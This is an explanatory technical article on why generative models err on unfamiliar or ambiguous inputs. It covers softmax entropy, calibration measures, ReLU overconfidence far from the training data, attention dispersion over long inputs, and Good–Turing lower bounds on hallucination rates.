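# Out-of-distribution inputs and flattened output probabilities: why generative models fail when data are sparse or prompts are ambiguous

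## Unfamiliar inputs, output probabilities and calibration

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlike a machine-learning model's training data by some stated measure. Models receive such inputs whenever people use them on data that differ from the data they learned from, a difference that researchers call distribution shift. Generative models, which produce text, images or other data resembling their training examples, turn each input into a set of probabilities over possible outputs. Software then picks an output by some rule, so an error can start in the probabilities, in the selection, or in both.

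### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is the simplest case. It sorts each input, say a photograph, into one of a fixed list of labels such as cat, dog, fox and wolf. For every photograph the network computes one raw score per label, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, and they need not add up to anything. The softmax function makes probabilities of them: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With K candidates and logits z₁ to z_K, candidate k receives

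p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Language models use the same function. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) covers both kinds of model with one definition. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the candidates are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. After the software appends one token, the model computes a new distribution for the next position, and this repeats until the answer ends.

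Two sets of four logits give very different results:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 0 | 0.973, 0.018, 0.007, 0.002 | about 0.15 nats |
| 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | about 1.25 nats |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. In the first row, the top candidate's logit is 4 points above the second-highest, which makes that candidate about 55 times as probable as the next. In the second row, the difference is half a point and the ratio is about 1.6. A program that samples from these probabilities would choose something other than the top candidate about 3 times in 100 in the first case and more than half the time in the second.

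The last column gives each distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives the usual definition for a language model's next token, H = −Σ p log p, where p is a candidate's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if one candidate has all the probability and log K if K candidates share it equally, which is about 1.39 nats for four candidates. Flattening is a rise in entropy as probability moves from the leading candidate to weaker ones. The formula doesn't depend on which candidate is correct, so a classifier that puts 0.97 on "cat" has the same entropy whether the animal is a cat or a fox.

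### The common account of errors

Explanations of why language models hallucinate, or produce fluent but false or unsupported statements, often start from missing knowledge. The University of Florida Business Library's *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* says that rare topics offer "fewer anchors" and that the model fills the gaps with nearby general knowledge. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a commonly cited explanation is that models tend to respond even when the query lies beyond what they have learned, so their repeated answers contradict one another. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses output probabilities, treating high token entropy as a possible sign of hallucination.

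Remarks like these suggest a causal explanation in which sparse training data or an ambiguous prompt flattens the distribution, no candidate stands out, and the software picks a weak one. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* has an example that makes this explanation plausible: "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". A reader can predict that a surname comes next, but not which one. "Smith" may be the best single guess, but it is still very probably wrong.

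The claim that unfamiliar inputs flatten the output distribution, and that flat distributions lead models to pick weak candidates, still needs testing because each step can fail independently. An unfamiliar input might leave the distribution sharply peaked on a wrong candidate. A flat distribution might also reflect real uncertainty about the answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model completing a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, with probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". The entropy is about 0.90 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three options, but a well-informed economist might give the same odds. Even when the distribution is flat, software that always picks the most probable candidate never picks a lower-ranked one.

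According to the same library page, AI typically delivers its errors with high confidence. This fairly describes the tone of the prose, but a flat distribution can produce an assertive sentence as easily as a peaked one can, so a reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which kind it came from.

The common account also treats three conditions with different causes as one. The first is an input unlike the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this distribution shift as a separate source of error, using the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The facts are elementary, but the wording may be rare in training text, and some models get it wrong.

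A question may be ordinary even when the training data rarely or never contain the fact it asks for. Kalai and his co-authors asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if it was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Birthday questions are common in text, and only the date itself was missing. The scatter of the replies suggests a spread-out distribution, so this case at least seems to fit the common account.

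Another problem is input ambiguity, where the prompt leaves open what the user is asking. For example, "When did the Giants last win the title?" uses familiar words, and the answer is well documented for both the baseball team and the football team. A follow-up question would settle which team the user means, but more training data would not.

A real prompt can be ambiguous and also concern something rare in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes three chatbots' answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" The chatbots expanded the acronym as a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context. The acronym is rare, and it may also have several meanings in different fields. One reply from each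 chatbot does not show whether its output distribution was flat or peaked.

### What counts as out of distribution

In small experiments, the boundary of the training data is easy to draw. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trains a model on points from a sine curve between −π and π, so anything outside that interval is OOD by construction. Even then, a training set can have gaps inside its boundary, where some kind of data is missing despite examples all around it.

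Researchers usually test classifiers on two kinds of unfamiliar input, which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* A shifted input, such as a blurred photograph of a dog given to a dog-and-cat classifier, looks different, but one of the available labels is still right. A foreign input, such as a photograph of a house number, fits none of the labels, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong. For shifted inputs, researchers can check whether confidence falls in step with accuracy. Because no label is right for a foreign input, they can only check whether the entropy of the output probabilities is high, as it ideally would be.

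Web-scale training makes both sorts of unfamiliar input hard to find. For years the standard test of robustness in image recognition was ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs from ImageNet, a curated and labelled collection. Models trained on clean ImageNet pictures had not seen such damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures with the same kinds of damage are easy to find in LAION, a vast collection of images scraped from the web. A LAION-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have learned to generalise, or it may simply have seen similar damage in training.

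Li and colleagues built a replacement from six artificial distortions, including mosaics of tiny pictures and checkerboards of uneven brightness, and offered three kinds of evidence that it is further from the training data. The first was the search through LAION. The second was difficulty, since models score near a plateau on ImageNet-C but much lower, and with wide differences among them, on the new images. The third was a distance between collections of images, computed from the features that a neural network extracts, which was about 70 between LAION and the new set and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Difficulty is the weakest of these as a measure of unfamiliarity, because they tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a reference model performed at chance, and a picture can be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information in it. The feature distance avoids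 this problem, but its value depends on the network that supplies the features.

Out-of-distribution inputs are even harder to define for text. Almost any prompt of a few sentences is a string of words that never occurred in training, yet models handle most such prompts without trouble, so new wording alone cannot make a prompt out-of-distribution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed statistical model of natural language for judging whether a sentence is probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that broad pretraining (the first, general stage of training) covers more of what users will ask, but the task rules, prompt style or tools may still change after training. It also notes that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training text.

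There are two practical ways around this. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, measures overlap with training collections directly. It estimates with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten open models have an overlap of no more than 5% with its reference set of unfamiliar images. Outsiders cannot measure this overlap for a model whose developer keeps the training data secret. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead trains a small character-level model from scratch on simple stories that were written by another language model and should contain no typos. It then puts one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, which lets the experimenter control the degree of shift. However, a small model trained on children's stories may behave differently from a commercial chatbot, so the results may not carry over.

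### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether a flat distribution is a fault depends on what the right distribution is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the true answer itself, as when several answers are correct. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so a good model should put all its probability on that answer. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, some more common than others, so a good model should spread its probability over them. The type 2 question is an example of output variability, in which a clear question has more than one correct answer. This differs from input ambiguity, which a clarifying question can remove.

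Tomov and colleagues turn the distinction into an equation. Write p* for the true distribution over answers and p for the model's. Then

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first term, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is zero when they match.

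Suppose a model assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers, which gives an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the question is which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, and the answers are insulin, cortisol and dopamine, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is the full 1.10 nats, because only insulin is correct. If the question asks for one component of the fire triangle, and the answers are heat, fuel and oxygen, all three are correct and about equally common, so the epistemic part is almost zero. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on p alone can separate such cases. To tell whether flattening reflects ignorance, a researcher also has to know something about the true answers.

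*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that next-token distributions with many plausible continuations are harder for neural networks to learn than those with few. So even when a model should spread probability across many continuations, it may assign them the wrong probabilities.

Free text poses a further problem because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If ten replies to a question about the capital of France consist of four that read "Paris", three "It's Paris" and three "France's capital Paris", the entropy over the exact strings is about 1.09 nats, although all the replies agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute entropy over meanings instead. They sample several answers, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and take the entropy of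 the groups. The ten Paris replies form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero.

The grouping involves judgement. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the replies "1998" and "1 October 1998" fell into separate groups, so the entropy was high even though a human reader would have seen little disagreement. They designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can miss errors that a model repeats consistently. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception, for example, may give the same wrong answer every time, with a semantic entropy near zero.

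### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, usually the probability it assigns to the leading candidate, and how often it is right. Unlike entropy, which describes a single distribution, calibration describes a long run of predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Weather forecasters face the same test, since it should rain on about 80% of the days for which they forecast an 80% chance.

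Language models can be calibrated in two senses, which Mattei and Loureiro call next-token and semantic calibration. Next-token calibration is checked by comparing the probability a model gives the next token with the token that follows in real text. Semantic calibration is checked by comparing the model's confidence in an answer with whether the answer is right, whatever its wording. A model could be calibrated in either sense but not the other.

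The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|.

If a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.5, of which 50 are right, the first group has a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy and the second has none. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. If 80 of the second hundred had been right instead, average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 0.70, so comparing only those two averages would show no miscalibration, but the ECE would be 0.30. Errors can also cancel within a group, so the ECE depends somewhat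 on how finely the predictions are divided.

Flattening and miscalibration are easy to confuse, but a model can show either without the other. Suppose 80% of the photographs in a collection show cats and 20% show dogs, and a classifier ignores the picture and always outputs 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Its ECE is zero, because its confidence is always 0.8 and it is right 80% of the time. Ovadia and colleagues call such predictions perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The outputs of some networks drift towards the label frequencies in their training data as inputs become less familiar. The classifier stays calibrated only if the mix of labels stays the same. On a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the same outputs have an ECE of 0.30.

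A distribution can also flatten too little. If blur lowers a classifier's average confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 while its accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the outputs are flatter but the model has become badly overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report other scores alongside entropy and ECE. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. In the first cat-and-dog collection, the classifier that ignores its input scores 0.16, and one that sorts every picture correctly with full confidence scores 0.

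Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as a remedy for overconfidence. This method divides all logits by one positive number, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of held-out examples. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature increases a classifier's entropy without changing the ranking of its candidates, so its accuracy stays the same. However, a temperature that fits familiar data can fail once the data shift.

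## What theory says about predictions far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common kind of classifier, built from rectified linear units, makes near-certain predictions on inputs far enough from the training data, whatever temperature is chosen. By contrast, a later theorem implies that attention weights flatten as the input gets longer. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. Both results depend on how large the differences between logits can become.

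### Why ReLU networks grow more certain

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as no unit in the network switches between these two states, the network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so its logits are an affine function of the input x:

f(x) = Vx + a.

The matrix V has one row of slopes per label, and a is a list of constants. V and a change when a unit switches, so the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one affine function on each. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this property.

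Now multiply an input x by a number t and let t grow, so that the point tx moves outwards along a ray. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of label k is

t(v_k · x) + a_k,

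where v_k is the label's row in V. The label with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others by a margin that grows in proportion to t, and softmax gives it a probability that tends to 1. The proof assumes that no region's V has two identical rows, which Hein and his co-authors consider almost certain in a normally trained network. Ties for the steepest slope then occur only in a negligible set of directions, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input.

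Suppose the logits of two labels differ by 0.2t. The leading label's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2t)), or about 0.55 at t = 1, 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50. Entropy falls from about 0.69 nats at t = 1 to 0.0005 at t = 50. A temperature of 2 would halve the logit gap, but the probability would still reach 0.99995 at t = 100.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by larger and larger factors until trained image classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

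Other architectures do give flat probabilities far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds a term to the logits that shrinks with distance from that example. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that each of K labels then gets a probability close to 1/K. Both kinds of network lack data there, so the missing data alone can't determine whether the output is flat or peaked.

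### Bounded inputs and normalisation

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so scaling an image along a ray soon takes it outside the set of valid images. Scaling can still produce overconfident predictions within that set. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise back to the valid range, four ordinary classifiers gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images. These images are contrived, and the theorem does not cover them.

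Many networks also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector of internal values and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the vector by ten beforehand makes almost no difference to the result. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence can't approach 1 in the way the ReLU theorem describes. Batch normalisation, by contrast, keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not necessarily on distant inputs.

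Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained until convergence limits the network's expected output for every input. In their small experiments with curves, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation levelled off. They also showed that no single limit covers every setting of the weights that minimises the training loss, so the guarantee depends on how training arrives at one of them.

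Bounded logits can still produce a sharply peaked distribution. Normalising a vector of 2,048 numbers gives it a length of about 45, the square root of 2,048. If the output weights for two candidate tokens differ by a vector of length 0.2, the gap between their logits can be at most about 9, which is enough to give the leading candidate a probability of 0.9999.

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use layer normalisation extensively. Their input is also a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot be multiplied by 10,000 as a numerical input can. The ReLU theorem therefore gives no reason to expect near-certainty on a strange prompt, nor is the bound on their logits a reason to expect a flat distribution.

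### Remedies for distant overconfidence

Hein and colleagues made half the images in each training batch noise and penalised the network for high confidence on those images. A stricter version searched near each noise image for one that produced higher confidence, and penalised that one instead. For CIFAR-10, both versions reduced average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the uniform value for ten labels. On noise altered to maximise confidence, the ordinary network averaged 1.000, the simple version 0.985 and the strict version 0.112.

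On real unfamiliar images, the benefit depended on how closely they resembled the training data. The strict version reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in different categories, average confidence stayed at 0.764. Scaling up inputs still produced high confidence, as the theorem requires, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

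Another approach replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proposes this because it attributes overconfidence to ignoring uncertainty about the weights. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a simple version of this method still leaves confidence at some constant below 1, which may be far above that of a uniform prediction, because the correction for uncertainty grows only as fast as the logit it is meant to offset. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) instead combines the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the pair's confidence falls as inputs move away from the data.

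Rashid and colleagues add a "none of these" class. The logit of an ordinary extra class would grow in proportion to t, like the others, and might not end up the largest. They therefore compute the extra class's logit from the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights, so that it eventually grows faster than any other. Suppose the two original labels have logits 0.2t and 0, and the extra class has 0.01t². At t = 10, the leading label has a probability of 0.67 and the extra class 0.24. At t = 50, their logits are 10 and 25, so the distribution is still peaked, but nearly all the probability is now on the extra class, which is the right answer.

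Rashid and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then fed it noise scaled by 10,000. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier accepted all of the noise, and the new squared version accepted none. Results for an ordinary extra class varied widely between training runs. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the squared version lost its advantage over the ordinary extra class. It wrongly accepted 6.0% of them, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary extra class and 51.1% for the standard classifier. The guarantee about very distant inputs thus added little on the images a deployed classifier is more likely to receive.

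### Why attention weights shrink

Transformers also use softmax in their attention heads. A head computes a logit for each item in the input, usually a token, by comparing a "query" vector with that item's "key" vector. Softmax turns these logits into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the items' "value" vectors. A head that has to select one relevant item needs to put nearly all its weight on that item.

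Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that softmax cannot keep a large weight on any one item as the number of items n grows, if the logits stay within fixed bounds. Suppose every logit lies between m and M, with spread δ = M − m. The numerator of any item's weight is at most e^M, and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least e^m, so no weight can exceed e^δ/n. Swapping m and M gives a lower limit of e^(−δ)/n. Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, an effect they call dispersion. A temperature θ changes δ to δ/θ, so a lower temperature delays dispersion but does not prevent it.

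A transformer's logits stay bounded because its vocabulary is finite and its layers are continuous functions, which map a closed and bounded set of vectors to another such set. Attention only takes averages, which can't fall outside the range of the values averaged, so the same bounds hold for inputs of any length.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's open models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B it averaged 5.69 across attention heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. The table gives the weight of one leading item when all the others have the lowest logit, the most favourable case for a given spread:

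| Items | Leading weight, spread 5.69 | Leading weight, spread 14.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.99999 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.99996 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.9996 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.996 |

An attention head with an average spread would lose its focus within a few thousand tokens, while the head with the widest spread could stay focused over a long document. The theorem guarantees that attention disperses at some length, but that length grows exponentially with the spread.

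### The maximum-finding experiment

Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to identify the class of the highest-priority item in a set. The training sets had 5 to 16 items, and each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. As the sets grew, the attention weights spread out and accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing would score 10%.

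Dispersion may explain only part of the decline. Adding items also brings the top priorities closer together. The expected gap between the highest two is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.001 with 1,024, so a network that computes priorities slightly inaccurately will sometimes give the wrong item the highest logit. Veličković and colleagues observed this too, and it is one reason they did not set the temperature to zero. Doing so would put all the weight on the item with the highest logit, even when that item was wrong.

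Their remedy, adaptive temperature, measures the entropy of the attention weights and uses a fitted curve to choose a temperature of at most 1, so it can sharpen the weights but never flatten them. Without retraining, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. For Gemma 2B, they also had to use it during fine-tuning, and it then improved results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. They describe it as an ad hoc method to which the theorem still applies.

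Another remedy is to multiply the attention logits by log n, so that their spread grows with input length and the theorem's assumption no longer holds. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show in a simplified model that log n is the critical rate. With less scaling, the tokens' representations collapse together, and with more, the tokens stop exchanging information. The critical rate depends on the model, though. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), which treats tokens as random points around a query in d dimensions, derives a rate of n^(2/(d−1)). *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero, so attention can stay concentrated however many there are.

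Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dispersion in a working language model. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on collections of 256 documents to pick out the one that answers a query. As they enlarged the collection from 500 documents to 10,000, the right document's share of the output of one important attention layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The model's success rate on web-search questions fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. Scaling by log n raised it to roughly 17%, which supports the diagnosis of dispersion.

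Adding documents also makes the task itself harder. A conventional search model, which compares the query with a separate vector for each document, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. In the language model, individual attention heads also became less likely to rank the right document first. Dividing by a larger sum can't change a ranking, so stronger competition from other documents must account for part of the failure. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, but this result alone doesn't show what happened to its attention.

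### From attention weights to output probabilities

Flat attention weights can lead to peaked output probabilities, even when a head averages many irrelevant items. The weights determine which parts of the input the head averages, and the network processes that average through further layers before computing the output logits.

Veličković and colleagues prove a link between dispersion and wrong answers. Suppose a network with one attention head must identify the largest value in a list. One list contains a single large value *a* and many copies of a smaller value *b*, and another contains only copies of *b*. Once the weight on *a* is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head's output is the same for both lists, so the network gives the same answer for both and is wrong on at least one. With a spread of 5.69, the proof guarantees an error only for lists longer than about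 38,000 items in the coarse 16-bit format bfloat16, or about 2.5 billion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, although errors can start at much shorter lengths. Veličković and colleagues also sketch an extension to deep transformers.

Under this argument, the wrong answer can still have a high probability. If the network has learned to answer "b" with 99% confidence for lists of *b*, it will do the same for the list that contains *a*, so dispersion inside the network would produce a confident error.

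*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) connects attention to flat output probabilities for tasks in which changing one symbol can change the answer. One such task is parity, or deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, where flipping any bit reverses the answer. The paper proves that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the transformer's final internal state by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. Long strings that differ in one bit therefore have opposite answers but almost identical internal states. A smooth output function can't assign the two answers very different probabilities, so performance measured by those probabilities falls to chance level.

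Chiang and Cholak (2022) show in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that such flattening need not cause errors. They build a transformer by hand that decides whether a string starts with a 1. Its output logit is positive if the first symbol is 1 and negative if it is 0, with a magnitude of half the attention weight on that symbol. With an attention spread of 5.69, the right answer has a probability of about 0.62 for an input of 16 items and 0.504 for one of 10,000. Picking the more probable answer is right every time, but sampling would be wrong almost half the time on the longer input.

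They also show that layer normalisation can reverse the flattening. It divides a tiny logit by its own size, so a suitable extra layer can make the output as confident as desired at any length. The result is exact only if the software omits the small constant it normally adds to avoid division by zero. In the ReLU setting, normalisation instead limits very large values.

### Saturation on one large value

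Softmax attention can also fail by becoming too sharp. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, consider a head whose leading logit exceeds every other by at least δ. Its weight is then at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−δ)).

As the gap δ grows, the leading weight tends to 1 and the head gives almost no weight to the other items, which they call saturation. They put the threshold at a gap of about 4, but the leading weight at that gap also depends on the number of items. It is 0.98 with two items and only 0.58 with 40.

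The formula that produced the table of shrinking weights also shows how the leading item's weight depends on the gap. With a fixed gap, the weight falls toward zero as items are added, but it rises toward one if the gap widens while the number of items stays the same. For n items, the weight is one half when the gap equals log(n − 1), which is about 9.2 for 10,000 items.

Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to predict whether statements such as "every number is positive" were true of sequences drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a sequence included the value 70, almost all the attention went to that number and the model classified the whole sequence as positive. The model could still classify the individual numbers correctly, so the information was available but the attention head did not use it.

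These models received each number as a multiple of one fixed vector, so a larger number meant a larger input and potentially a larger logit. When a language model reads "70" as text, the size of the number doesn't directly determine the size of the input. After fine-tuning on the task, the open language model Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers but still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

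Naim and colleagues propose replacing softmax with a scoring function that grows polynomially instead of exponentially, which slows saturation. Dispersion still occurs as n goes to infinity, because the proof of the 1/n bound holds for any positive scores that stay within fixed limits.

### Real inputs

The ReLU result refutes the idea that a lack of nearby training data always flattens the output. It can't be used to predict confidence on a particular photograph, because it only describes what happens as t grows without limit, not how the network behaves at finite t.

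Hein and colleagues found values between the two extremes on real unfamiliar pictures. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.949 on familiar test images, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.800 on house numbers. Its output was flatter on the unfamiliar images but still far from the uniform value of 0.10. The classifier of handwritten digits averaged 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten characters from a related collection and 0.654 on pictures of clothing, so its confidence fell further on images that looked less like digits. The CIFAR-10 classifier did not follow this pattern, since it averaged 0.825 on random noise, higher than on either set of unfamiliar pictures. Other theoretical work predicts that outputs flatten on unfamiliar images because a network's internal features shrink, leaving its constant bias terms to set the output.

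For language models, the dispersion theorem applies to one kind of shift, in which the input has many more items than the model saw in training. A short question about an obscure person's birthday isn't shifted in this way, so predicting errors on it requires a theory that sets lower bounds on error rates for rare facts.

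## What theory says about facts seen once or never

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a well-calibrated language model will get facts such as obscure people's birthdays wrong at some minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Counting the facts that appear exactly once in that text gives an estimate of the rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

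### Why unseen continuations keep some probability

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Researchers usually measure its error with the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gave to x. The same formula applies to each token. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the loss, one given 0.001 adds 6.9, and one given zero adds an infinite amount.

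Suppose a rare surname follows "my friend Mr." once in a thousand times. Giving it no probability would reduce a model's loss by about 0.001 nats on each of the other 999 occasions, but the loss on the remaining one would be infinite. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so a well-trained model assigns a little probability to a great many continuations that were rare or absent in its training data.

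Strictly, the penalty applies only to text the model encounters. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that recited random passages from error-free training data would never state a falsehood. It would also give zero probability to almost every new sentence, so it would be useless as a predictor.

### Estimating what the training data missed

The right amount of probability to reserve for unseen facts is the chance that the next fact will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance, devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the sample size.

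Suppose that of ten birthday notices, four are about Ada, three are about Ben, and one each is about Cleo, Dev and Eva. Three people appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next notice is about someone new is 3/10. The reasoning is that if we remove each notice in turn, the other nine still mention the same person when the notice is about Ada or Ben, but not when it is about Cleo, Dev or Eva. The removed notice would therefore have been about someone new in three cases out of ten. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of notices, so the estimate is crude for ten notices and good for millions.

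The 30% refers to people outside the sample. A model might memorise Cleo's birthday perfectly from her single notice. Her notice still counts because a sample with many names that appear only once probably comes from a population with many more names that are not in the sample.

### Why the reserved probability lands on falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala apply this estimate to what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that invents whole sentences of this kind will nearly always produce false ones.

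The proof assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact, that all of these are true, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also assumes regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Calibration here applies to whole statements, whatever their wording. The statements to which the model gives some probability z must have an average frequency of z in the source of the training text.

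A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in the source. Under regularity it has no way to tell the true ones from the false, and since the false ones are far more numerous, they receive nearly all of it. For at least 99% of training sets of n documents, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

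If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, there are a million false versions for every true one, and n is a million, then the last two terms total less than 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore make up the lunches it describes at least 49% of the time.

### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive a similar bound with a different argument, which also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. They compare generating text with classifying text as valid or invalid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. In the classification task, half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

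A language model can take this test without further training. One looks up the probability it gives each text and counts the text as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate on the test, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

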